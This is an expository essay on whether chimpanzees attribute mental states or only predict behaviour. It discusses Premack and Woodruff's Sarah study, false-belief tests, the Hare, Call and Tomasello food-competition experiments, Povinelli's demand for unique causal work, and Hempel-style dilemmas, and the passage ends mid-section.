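# What representing another's mind adds to representing behaviour

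## Representing a mind and representing behaviour

Mindreading, which psychologists also call theory of mind, means attributing mental states such as seeing, wanting or believing to another agent and using them to predict or explain its behaviour. For example, a low-ranking chimpanzee watches a person hide food in one of two cups while a dominant male looks on from across the room. When the doors open, she leaves the food alone. On other trials, when the dominant could not see the food being hidden, she often takes it. The natural explanation is that she holds back because he knows where the food is.

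Another explanation predicts the same restraint without mentioning anything the dominant saw or knows. He was facing the cup when the food went into it, and dominants who have faced food tend to go and take it. Chimpanzees do behave roughly this way in experiments, but experts disagree about why. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, concludes that the animals know what a competitor has and has not seen, and therefore know what he knows. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that a chimpanzee with a good grasp of behaviour would act the same way.

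A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can guide what its owner does. In *Vicarious Representation*, Nanay treats representing a thing as attributing properties to it. For example, the chimpanzee represents the left cup as having food in it. The content of a representation is how things would have to be for it to be correct, which here is that there is food in the left cup. If someone has since emptied the cup, the content is false, but the representation still guides what she does.

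Both explanations hold that the low-ranking chimpanzee has representations, but they differ over what she represents. On the first, she represents the dominant chimpanzee as knowing something, which makes her a mindreader. On the second, she is a behaviour reader, an observer who predicts what another agent will do from its observable behaviour and situation alone. Lavelle points out in *Mindreading and Social Cognition* that people ordinarily do this too. They anticipate one another at zebra crossings and in bus queues by knowing how people behave there, without thinking about anyone's state of mind.

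A behaviour reader can use general concepts as well as separately learned links between particular sights and reactions. On the account of Povinelli and Vonk, who are sceptics about chimpanzee mindreading, a chimpanzee who sees another purse his lips and bristle his hair need not store each such episode separately. She forms a general concept, "threat display", and from it expects a charge or a blow. Such a concept is a behavioural abstraction, a general category of observable behaviour or situation from which further behaviour follows, and it can be as flexible as one likes. Povinelli and Vonk say that sceptics who fall back on behaviourism are wrong, and that everybody in the debate agrees that the chimpanzee's mind contains representations. So evidence that an animal is clever, or copes with new situations, does not yet favour mindreading.

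### Sarah and the videotapes

The modern debate began when Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. An individual has a theory of mind, in their sense, if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this capacity a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because an individual who imputes them can use them to predict behaviour. They left open whether the chimpanzee's theory would be good or complete.

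Premack and Woodruff's subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had learned a simplified visual language and had done cognitive tests five days a week for ten years. They showed her a human with a problem, whereas earlier studies had given apes problems to solve themselves. In each of four thirty-second videotapes, an actor in a cage struggled to get bananas that were out of reach. The bananas hung too high in one tape, lay too far outside the cage in another, and lay behind a box in the other two. In the last tape, the box was weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer froze the final five seconds of the tape, gave Sarah two photographs in a cardboard box, and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. One photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah placed her choice beside the television and rang a bell. She was right on 21 of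 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

A second set of problems did not involve food. An actor tried to get out of a locked cage, shivered beside a dead heater, failed to play an unplugged phonograph, or could not wash a dirty floor because his hose was not properly attached to the tap. Sarah made no mistakes when choosing among photographs of a key, a burning paper wick, a plugged-in cord and an attached hose. The experimenters then gave her more similar alternatives (an intact, a twisted or a broken key; a wick unlit, alight or burnt out), and she made one error in eight choices, by the paper's corrected count. They attributed the error to a photograph too small to show the twist in the key.

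Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah saw an actor who wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also considered other explanations. Simple object matching could not explain her choices on the banana tapes, because every tape contained the same objects. But she might have recognised the start of a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. She had climbed and reached for things all her life, and from her cage she had watched trainers light heaters and wash floors. They conceded that they could not convincingly exclude generalisation from such experience. Four decades later, Tomasello objected that Sarah was only one language-trained ape, and that she may have been relying on an association between doors and keys.

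The third rival explanation was what the paper calls empathy, meaning that Sarah chose what she herself would do in the actor's place. To test this, the experimenters made new tapes with two actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", an acquaintance she showed no affection for. The photographs now showed either a good outcome or a bad one, usually a mishap such as falling over the box. Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, but only twice out of eight for Bill. Her choices depended on who the actor was, which counts against empathy. But they also suggest that she was picking what she would like to see happen to Bill, which is different from judging what Bill thinks. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, pressed this difficulty, arguing that the results mean little until one knows what Sarah took her task to be. On his account,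 she would have to switch between predicting, expressing a preference and predicting somebody else's preference as the series went on.

The only completed experiment that directly tested whether Sarah attributes knowledge found no difference between her choices for an adult and for a child. Sarah watched a woman and a four-year-old girl face the same six tasks, and chose between photographs of each succeeding or failing. An observer who thinks adults know more than children might choose the failure photographs more often for the girl, but Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for both. Premack and Woodruff thought the result indeterminate, since Sarah had had little contact with children and four-year-olds can in fact do all six tasks. Their reading is fair, but it leaves very little evidence for their claim that Sarah imputes knowledge. Most of the experiments meant to settle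 the question were still only planned when the paper appeared.

### Why false belief became the test

Even if the procedural worries were resolved and Sarah was predicting what the actor would do next, she could have done so without thinking about his mind. She might have known only that keys open locks and that people in locked cages end up using them. Bennett asked why she should not have reached her prediction by "purely behavioural computations", and thought the best available answer was that such computations would be far more complicated than reasoning about the man's beliefs. He could not judge whether this was true in Sarah's case, because he did not know enough about what information she had.

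The commentators also saw a more specific flaw. By Lavelle's account, the philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett (in *Beliefs about Beliefs*) and Gilbert Harman each observed that Sarah's choices could not show that she understood people to act on how they represent the world, because she needed only to think about the world itself. When an agent's beliefs are true, an observer who knows the facts can predict what the agent will do without considering those beliefs. Predictions based on the agent's beliefs differ from predictions based on the facts only when the agent is wrong. According to reasoning that Bloom and German (2000) trace to Dennett, an observer who correctly predicts that the agent will act on a mistaken belief understands that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action. Bennett suggested a test along similar lines, in which Sarah would see someone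 turn the key or sneak the box away while the actor was not looking.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment for children in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) recounts a version in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested is asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back. She knows that it is in the drawer, and will give that answer if she predicts from the facts. She has to set her own knowledge aside to answer "the cupboard".

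Four- and five-year-olds often give the right answer. Most three-year-olds do not, and they tend to name the drawer, where the chocolate really is, rather than guess. Several researchers had claimed that this age trend disappeared once the task was easy enough, but Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that it held across changes of wording, props and country. Children went from below chance to above chance over the preschool years in every country, though not at the same age everywhere. Lavelle puts the shift at around the fourth birthday for the Western European and North American children who make up much of the evidence.

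Failure is harder to interpret than success. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, work out that Maxi could not have seen the move, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. Bloom and German stress that this is hard even for a child who already understands that beliefs can be false. Success can also be disputed, because "people look for things where they put them" is a rule about behaviour and gives the right answer for Maxi.

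Psychologists still value the task because of what a child must understand about belief to pass it. Wellman and colleagues contrast belief with desire. One can think of a desire simply as a person's urge towards something in the world, such as Maxi's urge towards the chocolate. Maxi's belief is not a link of that kind, because he believes there is chocolate in the cupboard and there is none. To understand his belief, the child must think of Maxi as having a representation of the kitchen that can be true or false. Representing a representation as a representation is called metarepresentation, and it is more demanding than mindreading as such. Nanay notes that, on the original definition, attributing a mental state does not require representing another representation. An animal that thought a rival saw or wanted the food would be mindreading, even if it had no idea that rivals can be mistaken.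 Tomasello places great apes at about this level. He thinks they understand what others see and know, but regards the evidence on whether they understand belief as unsettled.

Other authors set different requirements for mindreading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives a standard reading on which a mindreader attributes attitudes such as belief and desire, attributes their contents, and appreciates how the attitudes fit together. For example, a mindreader understands that Maxi goes to the cupboard because he wants chocolate and thinks it is there. The entry adds that a creature may do less than this and still qualify. This report uses "mindreader" in the broad sense, which includes creatures that attribute only seeing or wanting. Claims about attributing belief need their own evidence.

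### Two attributions, one inside the other

The sentence "Sarah thinks that Keith wants the bananas" contains two attributions. The researcher who writes it attributes to Sarah a thought about what Keith wants, and Sarah, if the sentence is true, attributes a want to Keith. Bennett argued that behaviour reveals what an agent thinks only on assumptions about what it wants, and vice versa. He wrote that this holds for "our attributions to the chimpanzee, and for hers to the human".

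People easily confuse representing a mind with representing behaviour because they attribute mental states so readily, including the mental state of attributing mental states. Povinelli and Vonk argue that this habit would lead people to see mindreading in chimpanzees whether or not it was there. If humans and apes share old social behaviours, and only humans later acquired a way of explaining them in mental terms, then apes will behave in just the ways that humans take as signs of mindreading. Premack and Woodruff describe a similar habit in their 1978 paper, remarking that readers will find it natural to see purpose in the videotapes and may wonder who would not. This is evidence about how readers interpret the tapes, but it doesn't establish whether Sarah saw purpose in them.

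Keeping the levels apart also shows that a sceptic about mindreading can still attribute mental states to the chimpanzee. Someone who thinks the low-ranking chimpanzee only reads behaviour can say that she believes the cup holds food, expects the dominant to go for it and wants to avoid a beating. The sceptic denies only that any of her mental states is about one of the dominant's. The same distinction matters for appeals to simplicity. "She knows that he knows" may be the shortest description a researcher can write, but a short description can stand for a complicated process, and Bennett's argument from complexity concerned the inference that Sarah would have to carry out.

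The same two claims come up with machines. Dennett (1981) observed in *True Believers* that attributing beliefs to animals, infants, computers or robots invites argument. Someone who says that a chess program wants to protect its queen attributes a desire to the program. Someone who says that a chatbot has realised that its user is mistaken about the date makes a further claim, that the program attributes a belief to somebody else. People may find it useful, or irresistible, to attribute beliefs to a program, but that would not show that the program attributes beliefs to anyone.

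An observer who attributes a mental state must rely on something she can observe, such as a face turned towards a cup or a person's absence when some chocolate was moved. She must therefore already represent that observable thing, and she could predict behaviour from it directly. This raises the question of what also representing the other's mind adds to what she does. Part of the question is experimental, namely whether any test could reveal such a contribution and whether any has. Another part is philosophical, and asks what would make an inner state be about seeing or believing if only behaviour and features of the scene trigger it. Both parts arise for apes, infants and language models, and they bear on what people are entitled to mean when they say that an artificial agent has beliefs or understanding.

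## The demand that mental-state representations do unique causal work

Primatologists have recorded a subordinate male chimpanzee covering his erect penis with his hand while watching a dominant male nearby. Two of them, Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne, thought that such cases might rule out any explanation on which the animal thinks only about behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk disagree, because the subordinate has to notice which way the dominant is facing before he can conclude anything about what the dominant sees, and noticing that may be enough to explain why he covers himself. They complain that such reports never specify "what unique causal work the second-order mental state performs". They use "second-order mental state" to mean an animal's own attribution of a mental state, and its unique causal work would be whatever it contributes to the animal's behaviour that representations of observable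 features could not.

### Mindreading built on behaviour reading

Povinelli and Vonk (2004), in *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind*, compare two psychological systems that a chimpanzee might have. Andrews quotes their descriptions in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*. The simpler system, S_b (b for behaviour), holds a database of particular behaviours, general categories abstracted from them, and the statistical relations among these. It can use those relations to compute what another animal is likely to do next. The animal may have built the database from experience or developed parts of it under genetic control. The second system, S_b+ms, is S_b with an added ability to reason about mental states.

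According to the behavioural abstraction hypothesis, chimpanzees have only the first system. Tomasello recalls that in 1997 researchers already thought it clear that apes predict behaviour from cues, and were asking whether apes also understand the mental states involved.

Povinelli and Vonk's main argument is that the system for reasoning about mental states depends on the system for reasoning about behaviour. Because an animal has to infer mental states from behaviour, reasoning about them, they write, "does not allow an organism to skip the step" of detecting categories of behaviour and working out the regularities among them. In Andrews's reconstruction, the animal observes a behaviour, categorises it, looks up what usually goes with that category, infers the associated mental state, and then predicts what the other will do. But the look-up may already supply the prediction, in which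 case the animal doesn't need to infer a mental state to make it.

Defenders of chimpanzee mindreading argued that one concept of seeing is simpler than a long list of learned links between sights and reactions. Povinelli and Vonk reply that simplicity counts against mindreading, because a mindreader needs behavioural abstractions too. The mindreading account therefore posits both these abstractions and representations of mental states, while the rival account posits only the abstractions.

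One step in this argument is weaker than it looks. To conclude that the dominant has seen the food, the chimpanzee must be able to recognise that he was facing it. But she need not have learned that animals who have faced food go and take it, and without that knowledge she cannot use the category "was facing the food" to predict anything. Povinelli and Vonk assume that she has both the ability and the knowledge, which is reasonable for a chimpanzee who has spent years watching others eat but does not follow from her ability to read minds. Some theorists reject the assumption outright. Andrews notes that Alvin Goldman, who thinks people understand others by simulating them, holds that the database of behavioural regularities grows out of mindreading rather than the other way round.

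Povinelli and Vonk also propose how humans could have acquired the second system when chimpanzees did not. On their reinterpretation hypothesis, the common ancestor of the two species already formed behavioural abstractions, and the human lineage later added a way of redescribing the same behaviours in mental terms, which worked alongside the old system. They use the example of bats, some of which echolocate although their closest living relatives do not, to show that kinship alone does not settle which abilities two species share. They present the hypothesis as a possibility that the behavioural evidence does not exclude, and offer no independent evidence that human evolution went this way.

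It also implies that people often interact without mindreading. Povinelli and Vonk think it likely that S_b, the older system, supports much of human social life on its own, and that thoughts about mental states sometimes merely "go along" with a prediction S_b has made.

### The demand in symbols

Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling…*, which appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, restate the argument in a small formalism. It starts with any agent at all, mindreader or not:

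`b = f(g, r, p, q, …)`

The letter `b` stands for the agent's behaviour, and `f` for the process inside the agent that produces it. The letters in the brackets are state variables, the factors within the agent that its behaviour depends on, such as what it perceives, remembers and wants. The dots mean that the list may include other factors. The argument does not depend on which factors are on the list or how `f` combines them.

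Now suppose that an observer were telepathic and had direct access to what was going on in another agent:

`ms = f_mr(g*, r*, p*, …)`

An asterisk marks a variable as belonging to the other agent, so `p*` is the other agent's `p`. The process `f_mr` is mind reading in the literal sense, since it takes the other agent's inner states as its inputs. Its output, `ms`, is a state of the observer that carries information about the other agent's cognitive state, from that agent's own perspective. If the low-ranking chimpanzee believes that the food is on the left, her belief is not an `ms` variable, even if the dominant chimpanzee believes the same. She has an `ms` variable only if she has a state that carries the information that he takes the food to be on the left, and that state could differ from her own view of where the food is.

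No animal is telepathic, so a real mindreader has to manage with less:

`ms = f_ToM(r, p, …)`

The inputs no longer have asterisks and are now the observer's own states, such as her perception that the dominant's door is open and her memory of where the food went. The process `f_ToM`, named for theory of mind, must use these to produce a state about the dominant.

The formulas show why the demand is hard to meet. If `ms` is to affect what the observer does, it must be among the variables that determine her behaviour, which gives `b = f(ms, r, p, …)`. But `ms` is itself computed from `r`, `p` and the rest, so substituting the third formula gives `b = f(f_ToM(r, p, …), r, p, …)`, which depends only on `r`, `p` and her other first-person states. So for every mindreader there is a possible creature that has no `ms` variable and behaves the same way. The algebra does not show that such a creature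 would be simple, or that evolution or learning would ever produce it.

Penn and Povinelli take as their null hypothesis that an animal is using only its ordinary first-person state variables. They require researchers to falsify this before claiming evidence of a theory-of-mind function (`f_ToM`). This puts the burden of proof on those who claim that animals read minds, but failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. If chimpanzees could pass an experiment with or without mindreading, their passing it leaves open whether they read minds.

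To show how an `ms` variable can fail to do unique causal work, they consider an observable cue, C1, that is present exactly when another agent is in a certain inner state. An observer who responds to C1 will then do the same thing as an observer who responds to the state. A footnote relaxes the assumption of a perfect correlation, and the point still holds. If C1 is only a fairly reliable sign of the state, an observer with nothing else to go on will attribute the state wrongly whenever C1 misleads her, so her attributions bring her no advantage over the cue. The case is different when she can combine many cues for the same state, which is the situation that Whiten's proposal about intervening variables addresses.

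### The food-competition experiment

The example of the low-ranking chimpanzee who leaves the food alone comes from *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001). In several earlier experiments, chimpanzees had done badly when they had to beg for food from humans who could or could not see them. Hare and colleagues suspected that these tasks were unnatural, because chimpanzees compete for food and do not expect a human to help them get it. Their experiment therefore had chimpanzees compete with each other.

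Twelve chimpanzees from two groups at the Yerkes primate centre took part in the first experiment. The data came from the nine who ranked below at least one other, in 33 pairings. The two competitors sat in cages on either side of an empty one. An experimenter put a piece of fruit behind one of two opaque cloth bags in the middle cage, always on the side facing the subordinate, who watched everything. The dominant's door was either ajar or shut, and the subordinate could see which. The experimenters then closed the dominant's door before letting the subordinate in, and kept it closed until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage, so she had to choose before she could see what the dominant would do.

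Each pair had four trials in each of four conditions. In the uninformed condition, the dominant's door stayed shut while the food was hidden, and in the matching control it was ajar. In the misinformed condition, the dominant saw the food go behind one bag, and then the experimenter shut her door and moved the food behind the other. In the matching control, she also saw the move.

Subordinates got more of the food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching control for each condition. Both differences were significant at the 1% level on one-tailed tests. For both comparisons, Hare and colleagues report the largest rank sum possible for eight animals, so all eight whose scores differed between the conditions did better in the predicted one. The subordinates did not improve over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn the right response during the experiment.

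A second experiment tested whether subordinates keep track of who has seen what. One dominant watched the food being hidden. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters either left her where she was or replaced her with another dominant who had been elsewhere, and then showed the subordinate which dominant she was about to face. Subordinates got more food when they faced the newcomer, as did all seven individuals whose scores differed between the two conditions.

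The amount of food a subordinate gets is an imperfect measure of what she predicts, because a dominant who goes to the wrong bag leaves her the food whatever she was thinking. Whether she goes forward at all is a cleaner measure, but the results for it are less uniform. Subordinates held back significantly more often from an informed dominant than from an uninformed one. Six of seven also held back more in the control than in the misinformed condition, but that difference was not significant, and neither was the difference between the original competitor and the newcomer in the second experiment.

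In a third experiment, the dominant saw only one of two pieces of food reach its final place. Subordinates did not reliably prefer the other piece. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the changed nature of the competition. The result does not favour either side in the dispute about mindreading, because a chimpanzee who followed a rule about where dominants had been facing should also have taken the piece the dominant had not faced.

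"Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?" concludes that, at least when competing with one another, chimpanzees know what others have and have not seen. It is more cautious about the word "knowledge", which it presents as one possible description of what the subordinates keep track of. It also says it is open to debate whether the misinformed condition should be interpreted like a false-belief test for children.

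Povinelli and Vonk accept the results and offer a rule that would produce them: do not go after the food if that dominant has oriented towards it. When the food was moved, the rule has to concern its present location, so the subordinate in effect asks herself whether this dominant was there and facing the food when it was put where it is now. In the second experiment, she has to apply the rule to each dominant separately. In their example, Joe was present and facing the food, so he will probably go for it, while Mary was not present, so she probably won't.

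| Trial | What the competitor witnessed | Why go or hold back, on the mindreading account | Why go or hold back, on the behavioural rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing | She does not know where the food is: go | She was not facing the food when it was placed: go |
| Misinformed | The hiding, but not the move | She does not know where the food is now: go | She was not facing the food when it was put where it is now: go |
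| Informed controls | Everything | She knows where the food is: hold back | She was facing the food when it was put where it is now: hold back |
| Replaced competitor | Nothing; the one who watched has left | This one does not know: go | This one was not there: go |

The subordinates could not easily have learned such a rule in the middle cage. Dominants failed to approach on 11% of trials when they had missed the hiding or the move and on 7.6% when they had seen it, and the difference was not significant. So if subordinates held back because they expected informed dominants to go for the food, they must have brought that expectation from their lives in the group. Povinelli and Vonk think they did. Hare and colleagues had chosen food competition because it is natural, but Povinelli and Vonk argue that the more natural a situation is for an animal, the less it can reveal about mindreading,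 because experience and evolution will have supplied good behavioural rules for it.

### The reply from Tomasello's group

Tomasello, Call and Hare published *Chimpanzees understand psychological states* in the same issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* as Povinelli and Vonk's article. They claimed that chimpanzees understand some things about what others see and are trying to do, but denied that they have a human-like theory of mind. Two months later, in a reply titled *Chimpanzees versus humans* (2003), they added that "theory of mind" is a generic label for a wide range of processes. As Andrews reads them, it therefore matters little to them whether what chimpanzees understand counts as a theory of mind.

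*The Social Brain Is Not Enough* quotes Call and Tomasello's later claim that chimpanzees do not just see surface behaviour and learn "mindless behavioral rules". Povinelli and Vonk agree that the rules are not mindless, but they doubt that the rules refer to mental states.

Call and Tomasello (2008) have a better argument. An animal that has derived rules from watching others can predict what they will do in the same or very similar situations. An animal that understands what another is trying to do can also predict its behaviour in new situations. This is the kind of answer the demand requires, because it specifies what a mental-state representation would add. Whether it succeeds depends on how new a situation must be before an animal with many behavioural categories can no longer use them to predict what others will do. The arrangement in the replaced-competitor trials was new to the chimpanzees,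 and Hare and colleagues count the animals' immediate success as evidence of flexible understanding. But a chimpanzee that already distinguishes individuals who were present at an event from those who were not needs no new category for these trials.

### A recipe for rival hypotheses

The philosopher Robert Lurz generalised Povinelli and Vonk's way of answering Hare and colleagues. In a passage from his 2011 book that *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes, he says that since animals would have to attribute mental states on the basis of observable features, every mindreading hypothesis has a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis. The recipe has three steps:

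1. Take a mindreading hypothesis, such as that the subordinate holds back because she thinks the dominant saw the food.
2. Find the observable cues on which, by that hypothesis, she attributes the mental state. Here they are that the dominant was present and had a clear line to the food.
3. Delete the attribution and have her predict the dominant's behaviour from those cues directly.

Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, applies the two hypotheses to a child who predicts that her dog will run after a bone. On the mindreading hypothesis, the child observes that the dog's eyes are open and that nothing blocks its line of gaze to the bone. She judges from this that the dog sees the bone, and she believes that the dog runs after a bone when it sees one. On the complementary hypothesis, she makes the same observations but believes instead that a dog with open eyes and a clear line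 of gaze to a bone typically runs after it. Roche stresses that a creature with no idea of seeing could notice an unobstructed line of gaze, since one can define it without mentioning the mind.

Lurz calls the difficulty of designing an experiment that separates a mindreading hypothesis from its complementary behaviour-reading rival the logical problem. Ordinary controls can deal with other behaviour-reading hypotheses. For example, Hare and colleagues considered that a dominant watching the food being hidden might look threatening and put the subordinate off. This could explain the uninformed condition but not the misinformed one, because there the dominant watched the first hiding in the control trials too. That control works because the threatening look was never the supposed basis for attributing knowledge. But a researcher cannot hold fixed whether the dominant was facing the food and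 vary only whether he saw it, at least not with a normal animal in normal light. Lurz argues, according to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that every existing type of experiment on apes, monkeys, dolphins and corvids allows a complementary explanation.

Critics of behaviour reading object that its defenders can invent an ad hoc rule to explain nearly any result, which a contributor to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* calls a fatal flaw. Lurz's recipe partly answers this objection because the sceptic does not choose the rival hypothesis. Once the mindreading theorist has said which cues the animal uses, the complementary hypothesis is fixed before any data come in. The objection still applies to sceptics who add cues after seeing the results.

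The recipe also assumes that all the evidence for attributing a mental state comes from the other agent's behaviour and surroundings. Roche points out that some comes from the observer's own experience. He can predict that a student will call the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion unequal, partly because they look unequal to him. If the complementary hypothesis can include such evidence, it becomes harder to distinguish from mindreading. If it can't, researchers face a second rival hypothesis, in which an animal uses its own experience to predict behaviour without ascribing experience to others. Povinelli and Vonk's own proposed test, in which a chimpanzee learns how a novel object affects her sight and then meets someone else wearing it, depends on this kind of evidence.

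### Meaning, evidence and economy

When Povinelli and his colleagues ask for unique causal work, they could mean any of three things. They could mean that "she represents what he knows" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the representation does. They could mean that the sentence is clear, but that nobody has evidence for it until an experiment identifies an effect that only such a representation would have. Or they could mean that the representation is unnecessary, because the animal could compute everything it does from its representations of behaviour.

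Povinelli and Vonk say most plainly that an experiment cannot settle whether an animal represents mental states if the animal would have to infer the mental state from a behavioural category. They ask, about the dominant and the subordinate's hand, "how would we know". The 2007 paper's title refers to a lack of evidence, and the paper's null hypothesis is a rule for deciding when there is evidence.

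Some passages also suggest the claim about meaning. Povinelli and Vonk complain that anecdotes do not *specify* the work done. Penn and Povinelli open by saying that researchers do not agree on what it would even mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state. They treat this as a separate question from what would count as evidence, and try to answer it by defining an `ms` variable. But none of them can hold that a claim about mental-state representations is empty unless the representations change behaviour. According to the reinterpretation hypothesis, humans gained such representations while continuing to behave, for the most part, as their ancestors had, and Povinelli and Vonk clearly think that this hypothesis makes sense and may be true. A mindreading hypothesis can therefore have a definite meaning before anyone knows how to test it. The demand is that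 a researcher who wants to test one must say which role the representation plays.

Povinelli and Vonk say that behavioural abstractions "will suffice" for the whole body of chimpanzee data. Penn and Povinelli likewise treat it as causally superfluous to add that the subordinate holds back because she understands that the dominant knows. Both claims concern particular animals and the evidence then available. Povinelli and Vonk reject the general thesis that mental-state representations are unnecessary. They allow that mental-state variables could give the more economical account of some imaginary set of data, and in 2004 they called it possible, "even likely", that a creature with S_b+ms can predict and explain things that a creature with S_b alone cannot.

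They are right not to generalise. The substitution that removed `ms` from the formula for behaviour would work for any inner variable that an animal computes from others. A chimpanzee's category of threat display is computed from pursed lips and bristling hair, so her behaviour could be written as a function of lips and hair, without the category. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the logical problem to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who argued that if an animal's behaviour can already be predicted from its environment, there is no need to posit an inner state in between. Povinelli and Vonk cannot use that argument against mental-state representations without also ruling out their own behavioural abstractions. To favour one over the other, they have to compare what each would let an animal learn and predict, and what resources each would require.

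## Whether the demand could ever be met

Philosophers of science knew this kind of argument long before anyone applied it to chimpanzees. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) asked why scientists talk about unobservable things if they want to predict some observations from others. He starts from the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. The rule has exceptions, because some wood sinks and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better rule is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is lower than the liquid's. To keep the example simple, Hempel counts weight and volume as observable and specific gravity as theoretical. The theoretical term removes the exceptions and extends the rule to every solid and liquid. But anyone who has the better rule can drop the term and directly compare the solid's weight divided by its volume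 with the liquid's.

Hempel turned this into a dilemma in which theoretical terms are unnecessary whether or not they serve their purpose. If they do, they connect observations with other observations, and a law that connects those observations directly could replace them. If they don't, scientists don't need them. A theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 makes the idea of replacement precise. For practically any exactly stated theory, one can construct another that uses only observational terms and allows exactly the same deductions from observations to observations. But Craig's method turns every observational consequence, in one wording or another, into an axiom, which produces an infinite list that nobody could work with.

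Hempel also argued that the substitute can lose predictions. He imagines a small theory on which white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, burns the skin, and ignites at 30°C. The theory gives no observable property that is sufficient for being white phosphorus, so it allows no deductions from one observation to another, and Craig's substitute for it is empty. But a chemist who finds the first five properties in a sample will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and expect it to ignite at 30°C. One could add a rule that things with these five properties probably ignite at that temperature, but here the reason to believe the rule comes from the theory.

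### The mind reader's dilemma

Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that the logical problem is Hempel's dilemma with the animal in the scientist's place. She writes `s` for an observable situation, `cs` for the other agent's cognitive state and `b` for what that agent does next. (Penn and Povinelli used `b` for the observer's own behaviour.) Applied to the low-ranking chimpanzee, her argument has four steps:

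1. The chimpanzee is not telepathic, so she can attribute knowledge to the dominant only because she takes certain situations to produce it. She must know that `s → cs`: if he was facing the cup, he knows where the food is.
2. To pass an experiment, she must also expect him to do something. She must know that `cs → b`: if he knows where the food is, he will go for it.
3. If she knows both, she knows that `s → cs → b`, and therefore that `s → b`: if he was facing the cup, he will go for the food.
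4. But `s → b` is the rule that the complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis attributes to her, and it is enough to pass the experiment.

Every success at mindreading can therefore be redescribed as behaviour reading, however well researchers design the test. Halina concludes that sceptics are wrong to present the problem as a flaw in current methods that a better experiment could fix. She calls their position "second-order behaviorism", because they object to theoretical concepts in the animal's thinking but not in the researcher's.

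The third step holds up better as logic than as an account of how animals think. Someone who knows the rules of chess and the position on the board knows, in this sense, whether White can force a win, but may never work it out. Likewise, a chimpanzee may arrive at `s → b` only by reasoning through `cs`, in which case the attribution produced the prediction. If the links are merely probable, the step also needs the assumption that the situation affects the dominant's behaviour only through what he knows. So Halina's argument doesn't show that the chimpanzee in the experiment could have predicted the dominant's behaviour without mindreading.

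### Information and computation

The same result follows from Penn and Povinelli's definition of an `ms` variable. What comes next is a derivation from their definition, not an argument that they make. They have the observer compute `ms` from her own states, such as what she remembers (`r`) and what she perceives (`p`). Once `r` and `p` have particular values, so does `ms`, and learning its value cannot change the probability of anything:

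`Pr(b | r, p, ms) = Pr(b | r, p)`

So `ms` carries no information about the other agent's behaviour beyond what `r` and `p` carry. This holds however sophisticated the computation is, including in humans. Random errors in the computation make no difference, because noise unrelated to `b` carries no information about `b`.

Suppose a dominant animal can watch through either a door or a window as food is hidden. He goes for the food 90% of the time if he saw it being hidden and 20% if he did not.

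| Door, as she remembers it (`r`) | Window, as she perceives it (`p`) | Did he see the food? (`ms`) | Chance that he goes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Covered | No | 20% |
| Ajar | Covered | Yes | 90% |
| Shut | Uncovered | Yes | 90% |
| Ajar | Uncovered | Yes | 90% |

If the four situations are equally common, a subordinate who knows only that the door was shut should expect him to go 55% of the time. If she knows that he did not see the food, she should expect 20%, so `ms` predicts his behaviour better than the door alone. But if she knows about both the door and the window, she can read the right figure from the last column, and `ms` adds nothing to her prediction.

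A real chimpanzee has to learn what is in the last column. Suppose the window has always been covered until today, so her experience has taught her only the first two rows. If she has only a record of what dominants did in each situation, she has no figure for an uncovered window. If she works out whether the dominant could see the food, and has learned that dominants who saw it usually go for it, she expects 90%. She has the same `r` and `p` in both cases, but she can get more out of them in the second. She must already know, though, that an uncovered window lets an onlooker see. A behaviour reader with the category "had a clear line to the food" would also arrive at 90%, so the example supports having some variable between the cues and the prediction, but doesn't show whether that variable concerns a mind.

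"Unique causal work" can therefore mean two things. In a passage that Halina quotes, Penn and Povinelli ask for evidence that a theory of mind does something beyond the work that "could have been performed without such a function". If this means work that some possible creature could have performed without a theory of mind, no evidence will ever meet the demand. If it means work that this animal could have performed without one, using the experience, memory and categories she actually has, researchers can try to meet the demand, but they then have to find out what those categories are.

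### Many experiments instead of one

Halina considers the objection that her argument makes it impossible to study animal mindreading. She accepts that no single experiment can rule out behaviour reading, so she considers sets of experiments instead. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described two methods for finding out whether one thing depends on another. In the method of difference, the researcher changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. This cannot work here, because whatever changes what a dominant sees also changes something that the subordinate can observe. In the method of agreement, the researcher varies everything else and checks whether the effect still appears whenever that factor is present.

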